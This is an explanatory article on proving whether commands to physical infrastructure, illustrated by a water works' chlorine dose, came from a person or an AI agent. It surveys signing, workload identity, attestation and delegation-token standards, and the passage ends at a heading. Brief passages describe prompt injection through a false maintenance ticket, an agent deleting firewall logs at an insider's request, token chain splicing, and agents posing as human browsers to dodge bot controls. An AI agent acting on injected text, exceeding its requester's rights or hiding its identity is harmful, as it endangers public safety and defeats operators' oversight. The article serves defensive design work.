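# Attesting Whether a Command to Physical Infrastructure Came from a Human or an AI Agent

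## How a command reaches a machine, and what it says about its sender

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and robots. For decades, commands to that equipment came from a person at a control panel or from fixed logic that an engineer had programmed. Commands now also come from AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions with limited human supervision. Agents often use a person's login, so the record of a command may not show whether the person or an agent issued it. Attesting a command means supplying evidence about it or its sender that somebody else can check. People who work on the problem disagree about what that evidence should cover.

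A water works' control system might hold the chlorine in drinking water at a set-point, or target concentration, of 1.2 milligrams per litre (mg/L). An operator can raise the set-point to 1.8 mg/L by typing the number on a screen. An AI maintenance agent can make the same change by calling a programming interface (an API) on the same server. Both values are ordinary for drinking water, and the pump speeds up by the same amount either way, so neither the number nor the pump's response shows who sent the command.

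### From the screen to the pump

Engineers usually describe a command's path with the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's computers into levels, from the physical process at Level 0 up to the corporate network at Level 5. In Santander Pelaez's version, from *Controlling network access to ICS systems* (2023), a boundary zone between Levels 3 and 4 separates the plant's network from the office network.

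The path ends in a control loop, which the US standards agency NIST describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a property, here the chlorine in the water, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the set-point, calculates a correction and sends it to an actuator, here the dosing pump. The operator or the agent therefore changes only the stored set-point and never instructs the pump directly. The controller issues its own commands to the pump every cycle, using that set-point until it is changed.

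The operator's route starts at Level 2, at a human-machine interface (HMI), the screen staff use to watch and adjust the process. The operator has logged in, so the HMI can record the account name, workstation, time and change from 1.2 to 1.8.

The agent runs one level up, on a server at Level 3. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model surrounded by other software, including a "harness" that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it. At the works, the model produces text that amounts to "set chlorine to 1.8", and the harness turns this into an API call and attaches a credential, such as a token or key that lets its holder act as a particular account. The API log records that account. If the works gave the agent its own account, the entry carries the agent's name. If somebody pasted in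 the operator's token during set-up, the entry carries the operator's name, and only its route through the API distinguishes it from a change made at the screen. Even the route may not help, because some agents can also work a graphical interface directly, as Reid and colleagues note.

Both routes meet at the supervisory server of a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers readings from scattered sites and sends commands back to them. In one of NIST's examples, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new set-points as required. The server can also act on events it detects, so a new set-point may have no outside sender.

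In a common arrangement, the server forwards the 1.8 under its own identity to a gateway, a computer that receives commands from one network and reissues them on another. To the gateway, the server is the sender. The gateway rewrites the command in the older protocol used by the programmable logic controller (PLC), which runs the dosing loop at Level 1. Many of those protocols have no field for a sender's identity, and the PLC receives little more than an instruction to write 1.8 to a certain register. The PLC may record that the register changed and perhaps which device on the network changed it. The pump at Level 0 receives a speed signal.

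A careful plant keeps good records at the HMI and the API, but those records are not passed down to the machine with the command. An investigator who starts from the pump has to trace the command back by matching timestamps between logs, which depends on the clocks agreeing. Some commands also bypass the HMI and the API. NIST notes that field sites often have their own remote access for diagnostics and repairs, usually over a separate connection. A change made that way may not appear in the HMI or API logs. Some HMIs do not even require a login. In 2023, Santander Pelaez found 499 HMIs open to the internet, almost half of them running remote-desktop software without authentication.

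Investigators faced this difficulty at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida. On 5 February 2021, a change in the plant's SCADA software raised the dose of sodium hydroxide, or lye, which the plant used to control acidity. Staff noticed at once and reversed it. *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), attributes the change to unidentified "cyber actors" with unauthorised access, but also reports that the FBI could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. Two years later, the news site CyberScoop reported that a former city manager, Al Braithwaite, had called the episode a "non-event" caused by an overzealous employee. *Remote Access Attack on Oldsmar Water Treatment Facility 2021* (2025), from CyOTE, a programme that studies attacks on OT, still treats it as the work of an outside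 adversary who reached the HMI remotely. The accounts disagree about whether an outsider or an employee made the change. None involves an AI agent, but investigators at a plant that runs agents would have to rule those out too.

### Where AI already sits

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance written with eight other security agencies, lists established and potential uses of AI at each Purdue level. The table shows those uses beside the equipment at the example works.

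| Purdue level | At the water works | AI uses in the CISA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5: business and enterprise networks | Office computers, email, billing | AI agents and language models that improve workflows; analysis of plant and office data, including threat detection |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Database of past readings; the maintenance agent's server | Models that predict maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
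| 2: local supervision | HMI and SCADA server | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 1: local controllers | PLC that runs the dosing loop | Small pre-trained models on some newer PLCs, for anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 0: field devices | Chlorine sensor and dosing pump | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |

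Most of the AI in this table reads data and gives advice. According to the guidance, large language models, which most current agents run on, are typically found at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. An agent at those levels can recommend 1.8 mg/L, but a person still has to enter it.

Vendors now sell products that sit closer to the equipment. Siemens describes connecting commercial language models to its WinCC OA SCADA system through a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification for how AI applications call outside tools. Tatsoft's *AI-Native by architecture* describes an agent that runs inside the SCADA software itself, part of a set of AI features on general release since May 2026. The directory entry for Glama's *MCP PLC Core* describes a smaller tool that takes a request such as "Set temperature to 35°C", writes the set-point to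 a PLC within configured limits and logs the call. For water plants, Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* announces a learning system that works alongside existing controls and adjusts the plant's performance in real time.

These sellers' descriptions show that a treatment works could buy an agent able to change a dose, but not how many works have let one do so. The industry is still working out its own advice. According to Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook*, a water-sector alliance plans to publish a guide in January 2027 that covers where utilities should avoid agents altogether.

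The software between the model and the plant is the important place to record who sent each command. Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges* places governance in this layer, which controls the model's access to operational systems. It is also the last point where the system can easily tell an agent's call from a person's. If it forwards an agent's call under the operator's account, every log further down will show the call under that account. To prevent this, the CISA guidance recommends that owners configure their logs to give the AI an identity distinct from any ordinary machine or user identifier.

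### Authentication, authorization, signatures and attestation

Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World*, reduces authentication to the question "Who said that?" and authorization to "Who is trusted to do which operations on this object?" When the agent's API call arrives, the server authenticates it by checking the token and finding the account behind it. To authorize the call, the server then looks up whether this account may write to the chlorine set-point. Authentication identifies a principal, a holder of rights that the system recognises, which in Lampson's usage may be a person, a group, a machine or a program. A successful check therefore does not show whether a human is involved. Lampson (2006), in *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, adds that finding the source of a request is not simple in a system with many parts, especially when different authorities manage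 them. A works whose agent comes from a contractor and whose model runs in someone else's cloud is such a system.

A digital signature is one way to authenticate a message. The signer holds a private key and gives out a corresponding public key. The signer's computer calculates a value from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the value matches the message. If somebody changes 1.8 to 8.1 in the message before it arrives, the check fails.

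An older method, the message authentication code, uses a single secret that the sender and receiver share. *Risks of PKI* (Ellison and Schneier, 2000) explains why it is weaker evidence than a signature. The receiver can be confident that the sender produced the code but cannot prove it to a judge, because the receiver could have calculated the same code. A signature removes that doubt because the receiver can check it without being able to make it. Cryptographers call this non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed.

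Ellison and Schneier think this is too strong a claim. A valid signature from Alice proves that her private key was used, but malicious code on her computer can use the key without her knowledge. Requiring a fingerprint scan for each signature does not prevent this, because the code can wait for her scan and then substitute its own message for hers. They had viruses in mind. An AI agent on an operator's workstation is there with permission, but if it can use the operator's key, its signature looks the same as the operator's own.

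Attestation covers more kinds of evidence, such as which software is running on a machine or whether a person was present. Lampson describes an early form of software attestation. A computer can take a cryptographic hash of a program, a short value that in practice identifies that exact file, and treat the hash as a principal. When the computer starts the program, it issues a statement that messages on a certain channel come from that program. The receiver must still decide how far to trust that computer to run the program, because without that trust there is no reason to believe the statement.

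### Five questions inside "who sent this?"

Asked about the chlorine command, "who sent this?" runs together five questions:

1. Which key signed the command?
2. What software held the key?
3. Who granted the authority to use it for this purpose?
4. Was a person present?
5. Who decided on 1.8?

Suppose the works requires a signature on every set-point change. In each case below, the same command carries a valid signature from the operator's key.

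| What happened | Software that held the key | Who granted the authority | Person present | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator types 1.8 at the HMI | The operator's HMI session | The works, to the operator | Yes | The operator |
| The agent raises the set-point overnight with the operator's stored key | The agent's harness | The operator, perhaps without the works' consent | No | The agent, within whatever instructions it had |
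| The agent proposes 1.8 and the operator clicks "approve" without reading | The agent's harness | The operator | Yes | Open to argument |
| An intruder takes over the operator's workstation | The operator's HMI session | Nobody | No | The intruder |

A signature settles only which key signed. The remaining columns need other evidence, and each is hard to fill for its own reason.

Software was signing on people's behalf long before AI agents existed. In one of Lampson's examples, Alice logs in with a smart card, which signs a certificate for a temporary key on her login system so that she doesn't have to use the card again. The login system then answers challenges with the temporary key. The server receives a valid chain from that key back to Alice, but the chain doesn't show whether a browser or an agent on her machine is making the request.

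Authority depends on a history of grants. Lampson describes each grant as letting one principal "speak for" another about a certain set of statements, so that anything the first says within that set counts as coming from the second. The works lets the operator speak for it about chlorine. Policy determines whether the operator may pass this authority to an agent, but handing over a password or token passes it on in practice and leaves no record of the transfer.

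An operator can also be present and enter a command without having decided what it should be. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* that a cloned voice can impersonate an authorised operator. If a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as the shift manager and asks the control room for 1.8, the operator who types it is present, authorised and using the right key, but the caller chose the value.

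There are four views about which of these gaps to close. The first is that every agent should sign commands with its own key, so that nobody mistakes them for a person's. The second is that the record should trace authority from the person who first gave it, through every agent that passed it on, to the final action. The third is that dangerous commands should require presence checks, in which a person touches a device or passes a PIN or biometric check to prove they were there when the command was sent. The fourth is that the equipment should refuse any dose outside safe limits, whoever sent the command.

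## The view that every agent should sign as itself

When the maintenance agent at the water works uses the operator's login, the log records the operator as the source of the 1.8 mg/L set-point, and nothing later in the command path can correct the entry. The most direct remedy is to make the agent a separate principal, with keys that nobody else holds, and have it sign what it sends.

Giving the agent its own account and key would help the works even if nobody ever had to investigate a dose. The operator may need to change hundreds of set-points and the agent only one, so the works can give the agent much narrower rights. If the agent misbehaves, staff can cancel its key without locking the operator out. They can also look up everything the agent has done, which is hard when its commands are mixed in with a person's. The operator goes on logging in as before, and the works needs no new cryptography,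 since companies have issued keys to servers and other programs for decades.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

### What the security agencies ask for

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK took this view in their official guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance tells developers to build each agent as a distinct principal, with a "cryptographically anchored identity" and its own keys or certificates. An organisation should keep a trusted registry of its agents, tie each identity to approved roles, periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running, and refuse any agent or key that the registry does not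 list. Every call between agents, or from an agent to a service, should use mutual TLS, in which both ends prove their identity.

For privileged actions, the guidance also recommends that the agent supply a fresh cryptographic proof before each call, that authorised commands carry signatures, and that the agent prove it is running the expected, unmodified code.

However, the guidance is about IT environments, and it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude dosing drinking water. For plants it refers readers to the December 2025 OT guidance from CISA and its partners, which is less strict about identity. Under that guidance, the AI's logged identity should differ from machine identifiers as well as from people's, so a general service account that the agent shares with ordinary scripts would not be enough. But this recommendation concerns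 logging and does not mention keys, so a plant could meet it with a label that anyone able to edit the log could change.

In its voluntary guidance, CISA also advises owners to keep a human in the loop and to limit AI's active control of equipment without one, because of safety concerns and delays. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI system only makes recommendations, staff can put them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. Where AI updates control logic directly, CISA advises owners to add points at which a person can intervene, using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

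Human approval is easier to audit when the agent has its own identity. If the agent proposes a value of 1.8 under its own name and the operator approves it under theirs, the log holds two entries from two principals. If both use the operator's account, the log shows the operator approving their own change, and an auditor cannot tell whether anyone reviewed it.

### Issuing a key to a running program

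A person can log in with a password or a fingerprint. A program that has just started can offer only what is stored on its machine, and somebody can copy a stored secret. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for identifying programs without such a secret. SPIRE is its reference implementation. At the works it would operate as follows:

1. An administrator registers a name for the maintenance agent and lists properties that the genuine program should have. These might include the system account it runs under and the hash of its container image, the packaged file from which it starts.
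2. A SPIRE daemon, a small background program, runs on the agent's machine. The daemon first proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
3. The agent's harness starts and asks the daemon for an identity over a channel inside the machine. It sends no password. The daemon asks the operating system which process is at the other end and inspects that process's properties.
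4. If the properties match the registered ones, the harness receives a private key and a certificate that ties the matching public key to the agent's name.
5. The certificate expires, by default after an hour, and the daemon supplies a new one before then.

The inspection in step 3 stops a rogue process on the same machine from getting the agent's credential just by requesting it, as Otsuka and colleagues explain. The short lifetime limits the damage if somebody steals the key anyway. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them poorly. The payments company Block already runs SPIFFE in production as part of a larger identity system, according to Otsuka and colleagues.

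The agent can use its certificate to open a mutual TLS connection to the SCADA server. In mutual TLS, both the client and the server present certificates, whereas on an ordinary secure website only the server does. Each side checks that an authority it trusts issued the other's certificate. Each also signs a record of the opening exchange with its private key, which shows that it holds the key and has not merely copied a certificate. The two sides also agree on temporary shared keys, which protect everything they send afterwards.

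The Australian Signals Directorate recommends mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", but both ends share the keys that protect the command. The server can therefore be confident that the agent sent 1.8 but cannot prove it to an outsider, as with a message authentication code.

Mutual TLS also covers only one connection at a time. Otsuka and colleagues point out that systems beyond the receiving server cannot identify the original caller. At the works, the gateway could still identify only the SCADA server.

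### Signing the chlorine command

If the agent signs the request itself, the works can keep the signature as evidence after the connection closes. HTTP Message Signatures, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9421 in 2024, is a standard way to do this. The agent's API call is an HTTP request, the same kind of message that a browser sends to a website. Computers along the route may legitimately alter parts of the message, so the sender signs only selected parts.

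Suppose the agent decides at 02:14 to raise the set-point from 1.2 to 1.8. Its harness could sign these parts:

| Part of the request | Value at the water works | Why the harness signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | PUT, which replaces a stored value | Nobody can turn the request into a different operation |
| Destination and path | The SCADA server's chlorine set-point | Nobody can redirect the 1.8 to another set-point |
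| Digest of the message body | A hash of the text containing 1.8 | Nobody can change 1.8 to 8.1 |
| Creation and expiry times | 02:14:07 and 02:15:07 | Nobody can reuse the command the next day |
| Nonce | A random value used once | The server can spot a second copy within the minute |
| Key identifier | The maintenance agent's key | The server can find the right public key |

The harness puts these values into a standard text, signs the text with the agent's private key and adds two fields to the request, one listing the signed parts and the other holding the signature. The SCADA server rebuilds the text from the request as it arrived, finds the agent's public key in the works' registry and checks the signature. It also recalculates the hash of the body, compares the times with its own clock and rejects a nonce it has already seen. If everything matches, the server checks that the agent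 may change this set-point, stores 1.8 and saves the signed request. An investigator can verify that request later without trusting the server, because the server never held the agent's private key, but the works must keep a reliable record of which key belonged to the agent that night.

Web Bot Auth adapts the same method to agents that visit websites. An agent's operator publishes its public keys at a known address, so a site can check a signature from an agent it has never dealt with before. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging agents for web access, cites Web Bot Auth as an IETF working-group draft and lists a separate draft for a registry. In the 2025 drafts, a signature had to cover little more than the destination and its own validity period. That is enough for a website deciding whether to admit a visitor, but if a works copied this minimum, the signature on a request would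 not cover the value 1.8.

A related draft covers agents inside organisations. It uses tokens that require a fresh signature over each request's method, address, time and nonce, so a stolen token is useless without the private key. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the draft in April 2026, its security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

### Using hardware to vouch for software

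A valid signature on the 02:14 command shows that the agent's key signed it. Remote attestation adds evidence about the software that used the key. The IETF's RFC 9334 (2023) describes the parties involved. An attester, here the machine running the harness, produces evidence about its own state. A verifier compares that evidence with the values that genuine software should produce. A relying party, here the SCADA server, uses the verifier's result to decide whether to accept the command.

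The evidence has to come from something that the harness cannot alter, often a security chip called a trusted platform module. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The chip combines each new hash with the value it already holds. Software can add to this value but cannot set it back without restarting the machine, so a modified harness produces a different value. To request evidence, the verifier sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the current value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The signed number shows that the evidence was produced after the request.

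The works can link this evidence to the agent's signature by having the chip create the agent's signing key as well. The chip can then block use of the key unless its stored value matches an approved one. A valid signature on the 1.8 would then show that the approved harness had been loaded on that machine. This is one way to meet the Australian Signals Directorate's request for proof of unmodified code. It does not rule out a later attack, because an intruder who exploits a flaw in the harness while it runs may leave the chip's value unchanged.

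### How many agents sign

At the end of 2025, only one of 30 prominent agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests under RFC 9421, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Seven of the 30 published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. Six identified themselves as Chrome-like browsers and connected from home or local addresses, which made their traffic resemble a person's. For 21 of the 30, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was AI.

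The index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, so it could have missed an agent that signs without advertising it. It also leaves out agents built for a single field, such as water treatment.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a study of seven browsing agents, provides a partial update. In May 2026 it listed four of the seven as examples of agents that do not take part in Web Bot Auth: Atlas Agent, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern. OpenAI makes both Atlas and the one signing agent in the index. Wang and colleagues note that even agents that take part may choose when to sign.

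Agents have some reason to stay anonymous on the web, since identifying themselves may get them blocked. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots and sent all seven agents to their test site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which it lists as a verified bot, and the other six completed their tasks. The researchers think Manus was probably blocked because it identifies itself. A waterworks has more control over access than a public website does, because it owns the SCADA server, knows which agents it has bought and can refuse every unsigned request. The low number of agents that sign on the web is therefore weak evidence that signing would fail in a plant.

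### What the key does not identify

Even where a plant enforces signing, the key identifies a deployment whose parts can change. A contractor might switch the agent to a new model, rewrite its standing instructions and connect it to another tool, and the agent could still sign with the same registered identity. Otsuka and colleagues object that every current mechanism authenticates the "container" of an agent's identity, such as a certificate, and not the model, the instructions or the intent behind the next action.

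An agent can also send a harmful command without any change to its software. In prompt injection, someone places text in an agent's inputs that makes it follow their instructions. If the agent sets 1.8 because of a false maintenance ticket, its signature on the command is still genuine. In a similar example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, although the insider has no right to delete them. A signed record would identify the agent but not the insider. Delegation tokens are meant to fill part of that gap by also identifying the person the agent is acting for.

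One reply is to tie an agent's identity to more of its components. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal that puts hashes of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document, so that changing the model invalidates the identity. A plant could also include hashes of the agent's standing instructions and tool list, and the contractor would then have to register each change before the agent could sign again.

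This is harder when the harness calls a model in a vendor's cloud. Attestation on the works' own machine covers the harness, but the vendor would have to provide separate evidence about its servers. Even a complete description of the agent would not explain why it chose 1.8, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) divides the problem into three links: to the agent's identity, to the particular request it is authorised to make, and to the program that runs. It describes connecting them as an open problem. The signed chlorine command supplies the first link and part of the second, and hardware attestation helps somewhat with the third.

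Where signing happens also matters, because if the harness can use the key freely, whoever controls the harness can sign any command. The works could instead put a separate program between the agent and the SCADA server to sign the commands it receives. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a paper on signed receipts for agents' actions, ranks signing inside the agent's process as the weakest arrangement. Its alternatives are an intermediary that the operator runs and an independent outside witness, though the witness was still only planned.

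A person could also pass off a command as the agent's. Xu and Li (2026) observe in *Proof-of-Agentness* that a signed request authenticates an identity the agent's operator asserted, and that an ordinary script can use the same identity. By the same reasoning, an employee with access to the agent's server could send 1.8 under the agent's key and let the agent be blamed.

Xu and Li propose testing whether a language model is taking part. Their server fills a story template with random facts and asks a question whose answer it has already calculated. The eight language models they tested answered with 96.5% accuracy overall, using an average of 1,647 tokens, the units of text that models process. The questions are meant to defeat simple scripts, a sensible aim for keeping automated junk off a website. They would be little help at the water works, where the employee could read the story and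 answer the question.

A supporter of agent keys can accept most of these objections and still want the keys. The signature on the 02:14 command would lead investigators to one deployment. The contractor's change history could then show which model and instructions were in use, and the harness's logs might contain the false maintenance ticket. If the agent had used the operator's login, investigators would probably have started by questioning the operator.

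### Agents that never enrol

The harder case is an agent that never receives its own key. Someone at the facility might give an AI tool an operator's token without telling anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate's rule against unlisted keys does not help, because the operator's credential is valid. The registry could even make matters worse, because staff who expect agents to sign as agents may assume that any command without an agent's signature came from a person.

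Wang and colleagues tried to recognise such agents by their behaviour, recording their seven agents and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum. People moved the mouse continuously, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the place they clicked. People also typed more slowly and less evenly. A classifier trained on these recordings scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed and false identifications. The score fell as low as 0.63 on a type of task absent from its training, but stayed above 0.93 when the classifier also used details of the browser.

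In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that combines visitors' behaviour on the page with traces of how their software connects to the website. In their experiment, it told six agents, human visitors and traditional web crawlers apart with 100% accuracy. After only three requests, however, it scored just over 0.6 on the same kind of measure.

Similar methods might catch an agent that operates an HMI through its graphical interface, but both studies used test websites, not control rooms. An agent that calls the API directly leaves no mouse movements to analyse, only the timing and form of its requests. Developers can also make agents behave more like people, and Wang and colleagues expect an arms race. An unusual pattern might justify calling the control room to ask whether the operator entered 1.8. It would be a poor reason to block the command automatically,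 since a false alarm could stop an operator from correcting a dangerous dose.

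## The view that the record should run from the person through every agent

If the maintenance agent signs the 02:14 command with its own key, the water works can show which agent raised the chlorine to 1.8 mg/L, but not whom the agent was working for. The operator on shift might have asked for the change, or a contractor, or another agent that had misread its own instructions. Supporters of delegation records think this matters more than which agent signed. The operator may be allowed to change the dose even if the contractor is not, so the SCADA server should check whose authority the agent carries before accepting the command. Investigators need the same information afterwards, because they cannot question or discipline software.

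Supporters of this view want the record to be a delegation chain, the sequence of grants from a person through one or more agents to the final action. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want a service to be able to verify that its caller is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. An agent's certificate establishes only that the caller is a particular agent.

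Companies already let software act for people through OAuth 2.0, the system behind the screen that asks whether an app may read a user's calendar. OAuth assumes that the person is there to agree and that one app then calls one service, but agents often act long after the person has left and pass tasks among themselves. Otsuka and colleagues argue that a company that applies OAuth to agents unchanged ends up either letting the agent replay the person's token or giving it a broad, permanent key.

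### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth to longer chains and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Suppose the operator asks a planning agent to look after the chlorine overnight, and the planning agent hands the job to the maintenance agent. If the maintenance agent impersonates the operator, its token identifies only the operator, and the SCADA server cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, the token identifies both the operator and the agent acting for them.

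The works' authorization server, which issues its tokens, would handle the hand-over like this:

1. The planning agent passes on the task along with its own token, which already identifies the operator as the person it acts for.
2. The maintenance agent sends that token to the authorization server as the "subject token", and proof of its own identity as the "actor token".
3. The authorization server checks both and decides whether this agent may act for the operator. The subject token can help by including a "may_act" entry, which lists who is allowed to.
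4. The server issues a new token for use at the SCADA server.

If the maintenance agent leaves out the actor token, the server can only issue an impersonation token. The new delegation token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "waterworks-login",
  "aud": "scada-server",
  "exp": 1796177707,
  "sub": "operator-17",
  "scope": "chlorine-setpoint:write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "maintenance-agent",
    "act": {
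      "sub": "planning-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

Each line is a "claim". The "iss" claim identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the system that should accept it. The "exp" claim is the expiry time, here 02:15:07 on 2 December 2026, written as seconds since 1970. The first "sub", for subject, is the person whose authority the token carries. The "act" claim holds the current actor, and the "act" nested inside it holds the previous one, so the chain runs from the operator to the planning agent to the maintenance agent.

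When the SCADA server decides whether to accept the command, it may consider only the outer claims and the current actor. It must ignore the planning agent, because Jones and colleagues treat earlier actors as "informational only". If the works stopped trusting the planning agent at midnight, the server could not refuse the 02:14 command on the grounds that it had come through that agent. Cancelling the planning agent's token might not help either, since an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. The works would also have to cancel the maintenance agent's token or rely on it expiring soon.

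The token also does not specify the value 1.8. It permits the agent to write to the set-point, and the request contains the value. The agent can link the token to the value by including the token among the parts of the request that it signs.

Nested claims are weaker evidence than they look, because no step in the chain has its own signature. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up circulated on a mailing list, describes how an attacker who holds two genuine tokens can combine steps from each into a history that never happened. An authorization server normally signs the whole token, so the attacker would still need a server to issue the false combination. If a server did, the SCADA server could not detect the error from the token.

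### A grant that the user signs

In Token Exchange, the authorization server vouches for the delegation. South and colleagues want the person to sign it. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, the layer on top of OAuth that many websites use for logins, and has three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the one an ordinary login produces, and describes the operator.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent. It may be only an identifier, or may include the agent's capabilities, its known limitations and its links to other systems.
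- The delegation token authorises that agent to act for that user. The operator signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, so nobody can reuse it with a different agent.

The delegation token also specifies what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the operator has withdrawn it. It can include an address to which the SCADA server sends reports of what the agent did.

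Writing down what an agent may do is difficult. The operator might say, "Keep the chlorine steady tonight, but leave the lye alone." A language model can interpret that sentence, but South and colleagues don't consider its interpretation reliable enough to enforce permissions. They propose that a model translate the sentence into a fixed rule, such as permission to write only to the chlorine set-point, which the operator would check and ordinary software would enforce. A tricked agent could still misuse the chlorine set-point but could not reach the lye.

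The operator may miss a mistake in the translation, particularly in a long rule, and a prompt injection could make the model write a broader rule than the operator intended. South and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave testing of the translation to future work. They also warn that a login provider that handles every agent's sign-ins could track what those agents do across services. A facility that runs its own login server would avoid most of this tracking.

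### The drafts at the IETF

The IETF has many drafts but no finished standard for agents that act on behalf of users. An individual can submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless someone revises it. A draft first shows wider support when a working group adopts it.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing OAuth and software-identity standards to agents, and introduces no new protocol. Kasselman, Lombardo and their colleagues work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. The Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments group has adopted the draft, and by September 2026 a working-group draft had replaced the original version.

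Several individual drafts try to fix problems with the "act" claim. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 allows nested actors but has no common rules for extending or validating the chain. It defines six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain the receiver sees and whether the receiver can verify the steps or must accept them as declared. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common structure for the claim and a way to classify actors, which could help a SCADA server tell an AI agent from an ordinary script.

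*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) focuses on narrowing an agent's authority at each exchange and tying tokens to their rightful holder. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation over several steps. An earlier attempt, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), lapsed in February 2026. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no widely deployed token format that carried a verifiable chain from the person through every agent. An infrastructure operator that wanted one today would have to choose an unfinished design or build its own.

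### Human Delegation Provenance

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes Human Delegation Provenance, a token that travels with a task and gains a signed entry, or "hop", for each agent that handles it. This individual proposal sets out the whole chain in detail and has an extension for physical equipment. Dalugoda works at Helixar, a New Zealand company that markets a product for detecting when such records are missing.

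The token has six parts, shown here for the chlorine task:

| Part | What it holds | At the water works |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The version of the format | 0.1 |
| Header | Token number, issue and expiry times, session | Issued at 18:00, expires at 06:00, night-shift session |
| Principal | The person who authorised the task | The operator's staff number |
| Scope | The request in plain language, the sensitivity of the data, whether the agent may use the network or store data, and optionally its tools and a maximum number of hops | "Keep chlorine in the normal range tonight"; the set-point tool |
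| Chain | One hop per delegation, with the agent, the time and a summary of the action | Empty at 18:00 |
| Signature | The root signature | The issuer's signature over the parts above |

The issuer is the person or system that creates the token on the operator's behalf. It writes the header, principal and scope in a standard form, so that the same contents always produce the same bytes. It then signs them together with the empty chain. This root signature fixes what the operator authorised.

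At 01:50 the planning agent adds hop 1, "ask the maintenance agent to check chlorine". At 02:14 the maintenance agent adds hop 2, "raise set-point from 1.2 to 1.8". The signatures build on one another:

```
root  = sign(version, header, principal, scope, empty chain)
sig 1 = sign(root, hop 1)
sig 2 = sign(root, hop 1 with sig 1, hop 2)
```

If someone later changes hop 1, signatures 1 and 2 no longer match. Nobody can move a hop to another operator's token either, because every signature includes the original token's root signature.

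In the March 2026 version, whoever received the token ran seven checks and rejected it at the first failure. A revised draft, Dalugoda (2026), in *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*, cut them to five that October:

| Check in March 2026 | What it catches | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version | A format the checker doesn't recognise | Kept |
| 2. Expiry | A token used too late | Dropped; auditors report late hops |
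| 3. Root signature | A changed operator, request or scope | Kept |
| 4. Hop sequence | Missing or duplicate hops | Kept, with checks on time order and on which hop led to which |
| 5. Hop signatures | Altered or invented hops | Kept |
| 6. Maximum hops | A chain longer than the token allows | Kept |
| 7. Session | A token copied from another session | Dropped; auditors can compare sessions |

All seven checks work offline. The checker needs the issuer's 32-byte public key, the session identifier and the time, or just the key under the October draft. This suits a plant whose control network has no internet connection, and an auditor can check the token years later without contacting the company that issued it. Dalugoda says all the checks take under two milliseconds for a ten-hop chain, but the paper describes no experiment to support that figure.

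### From permission slip to record

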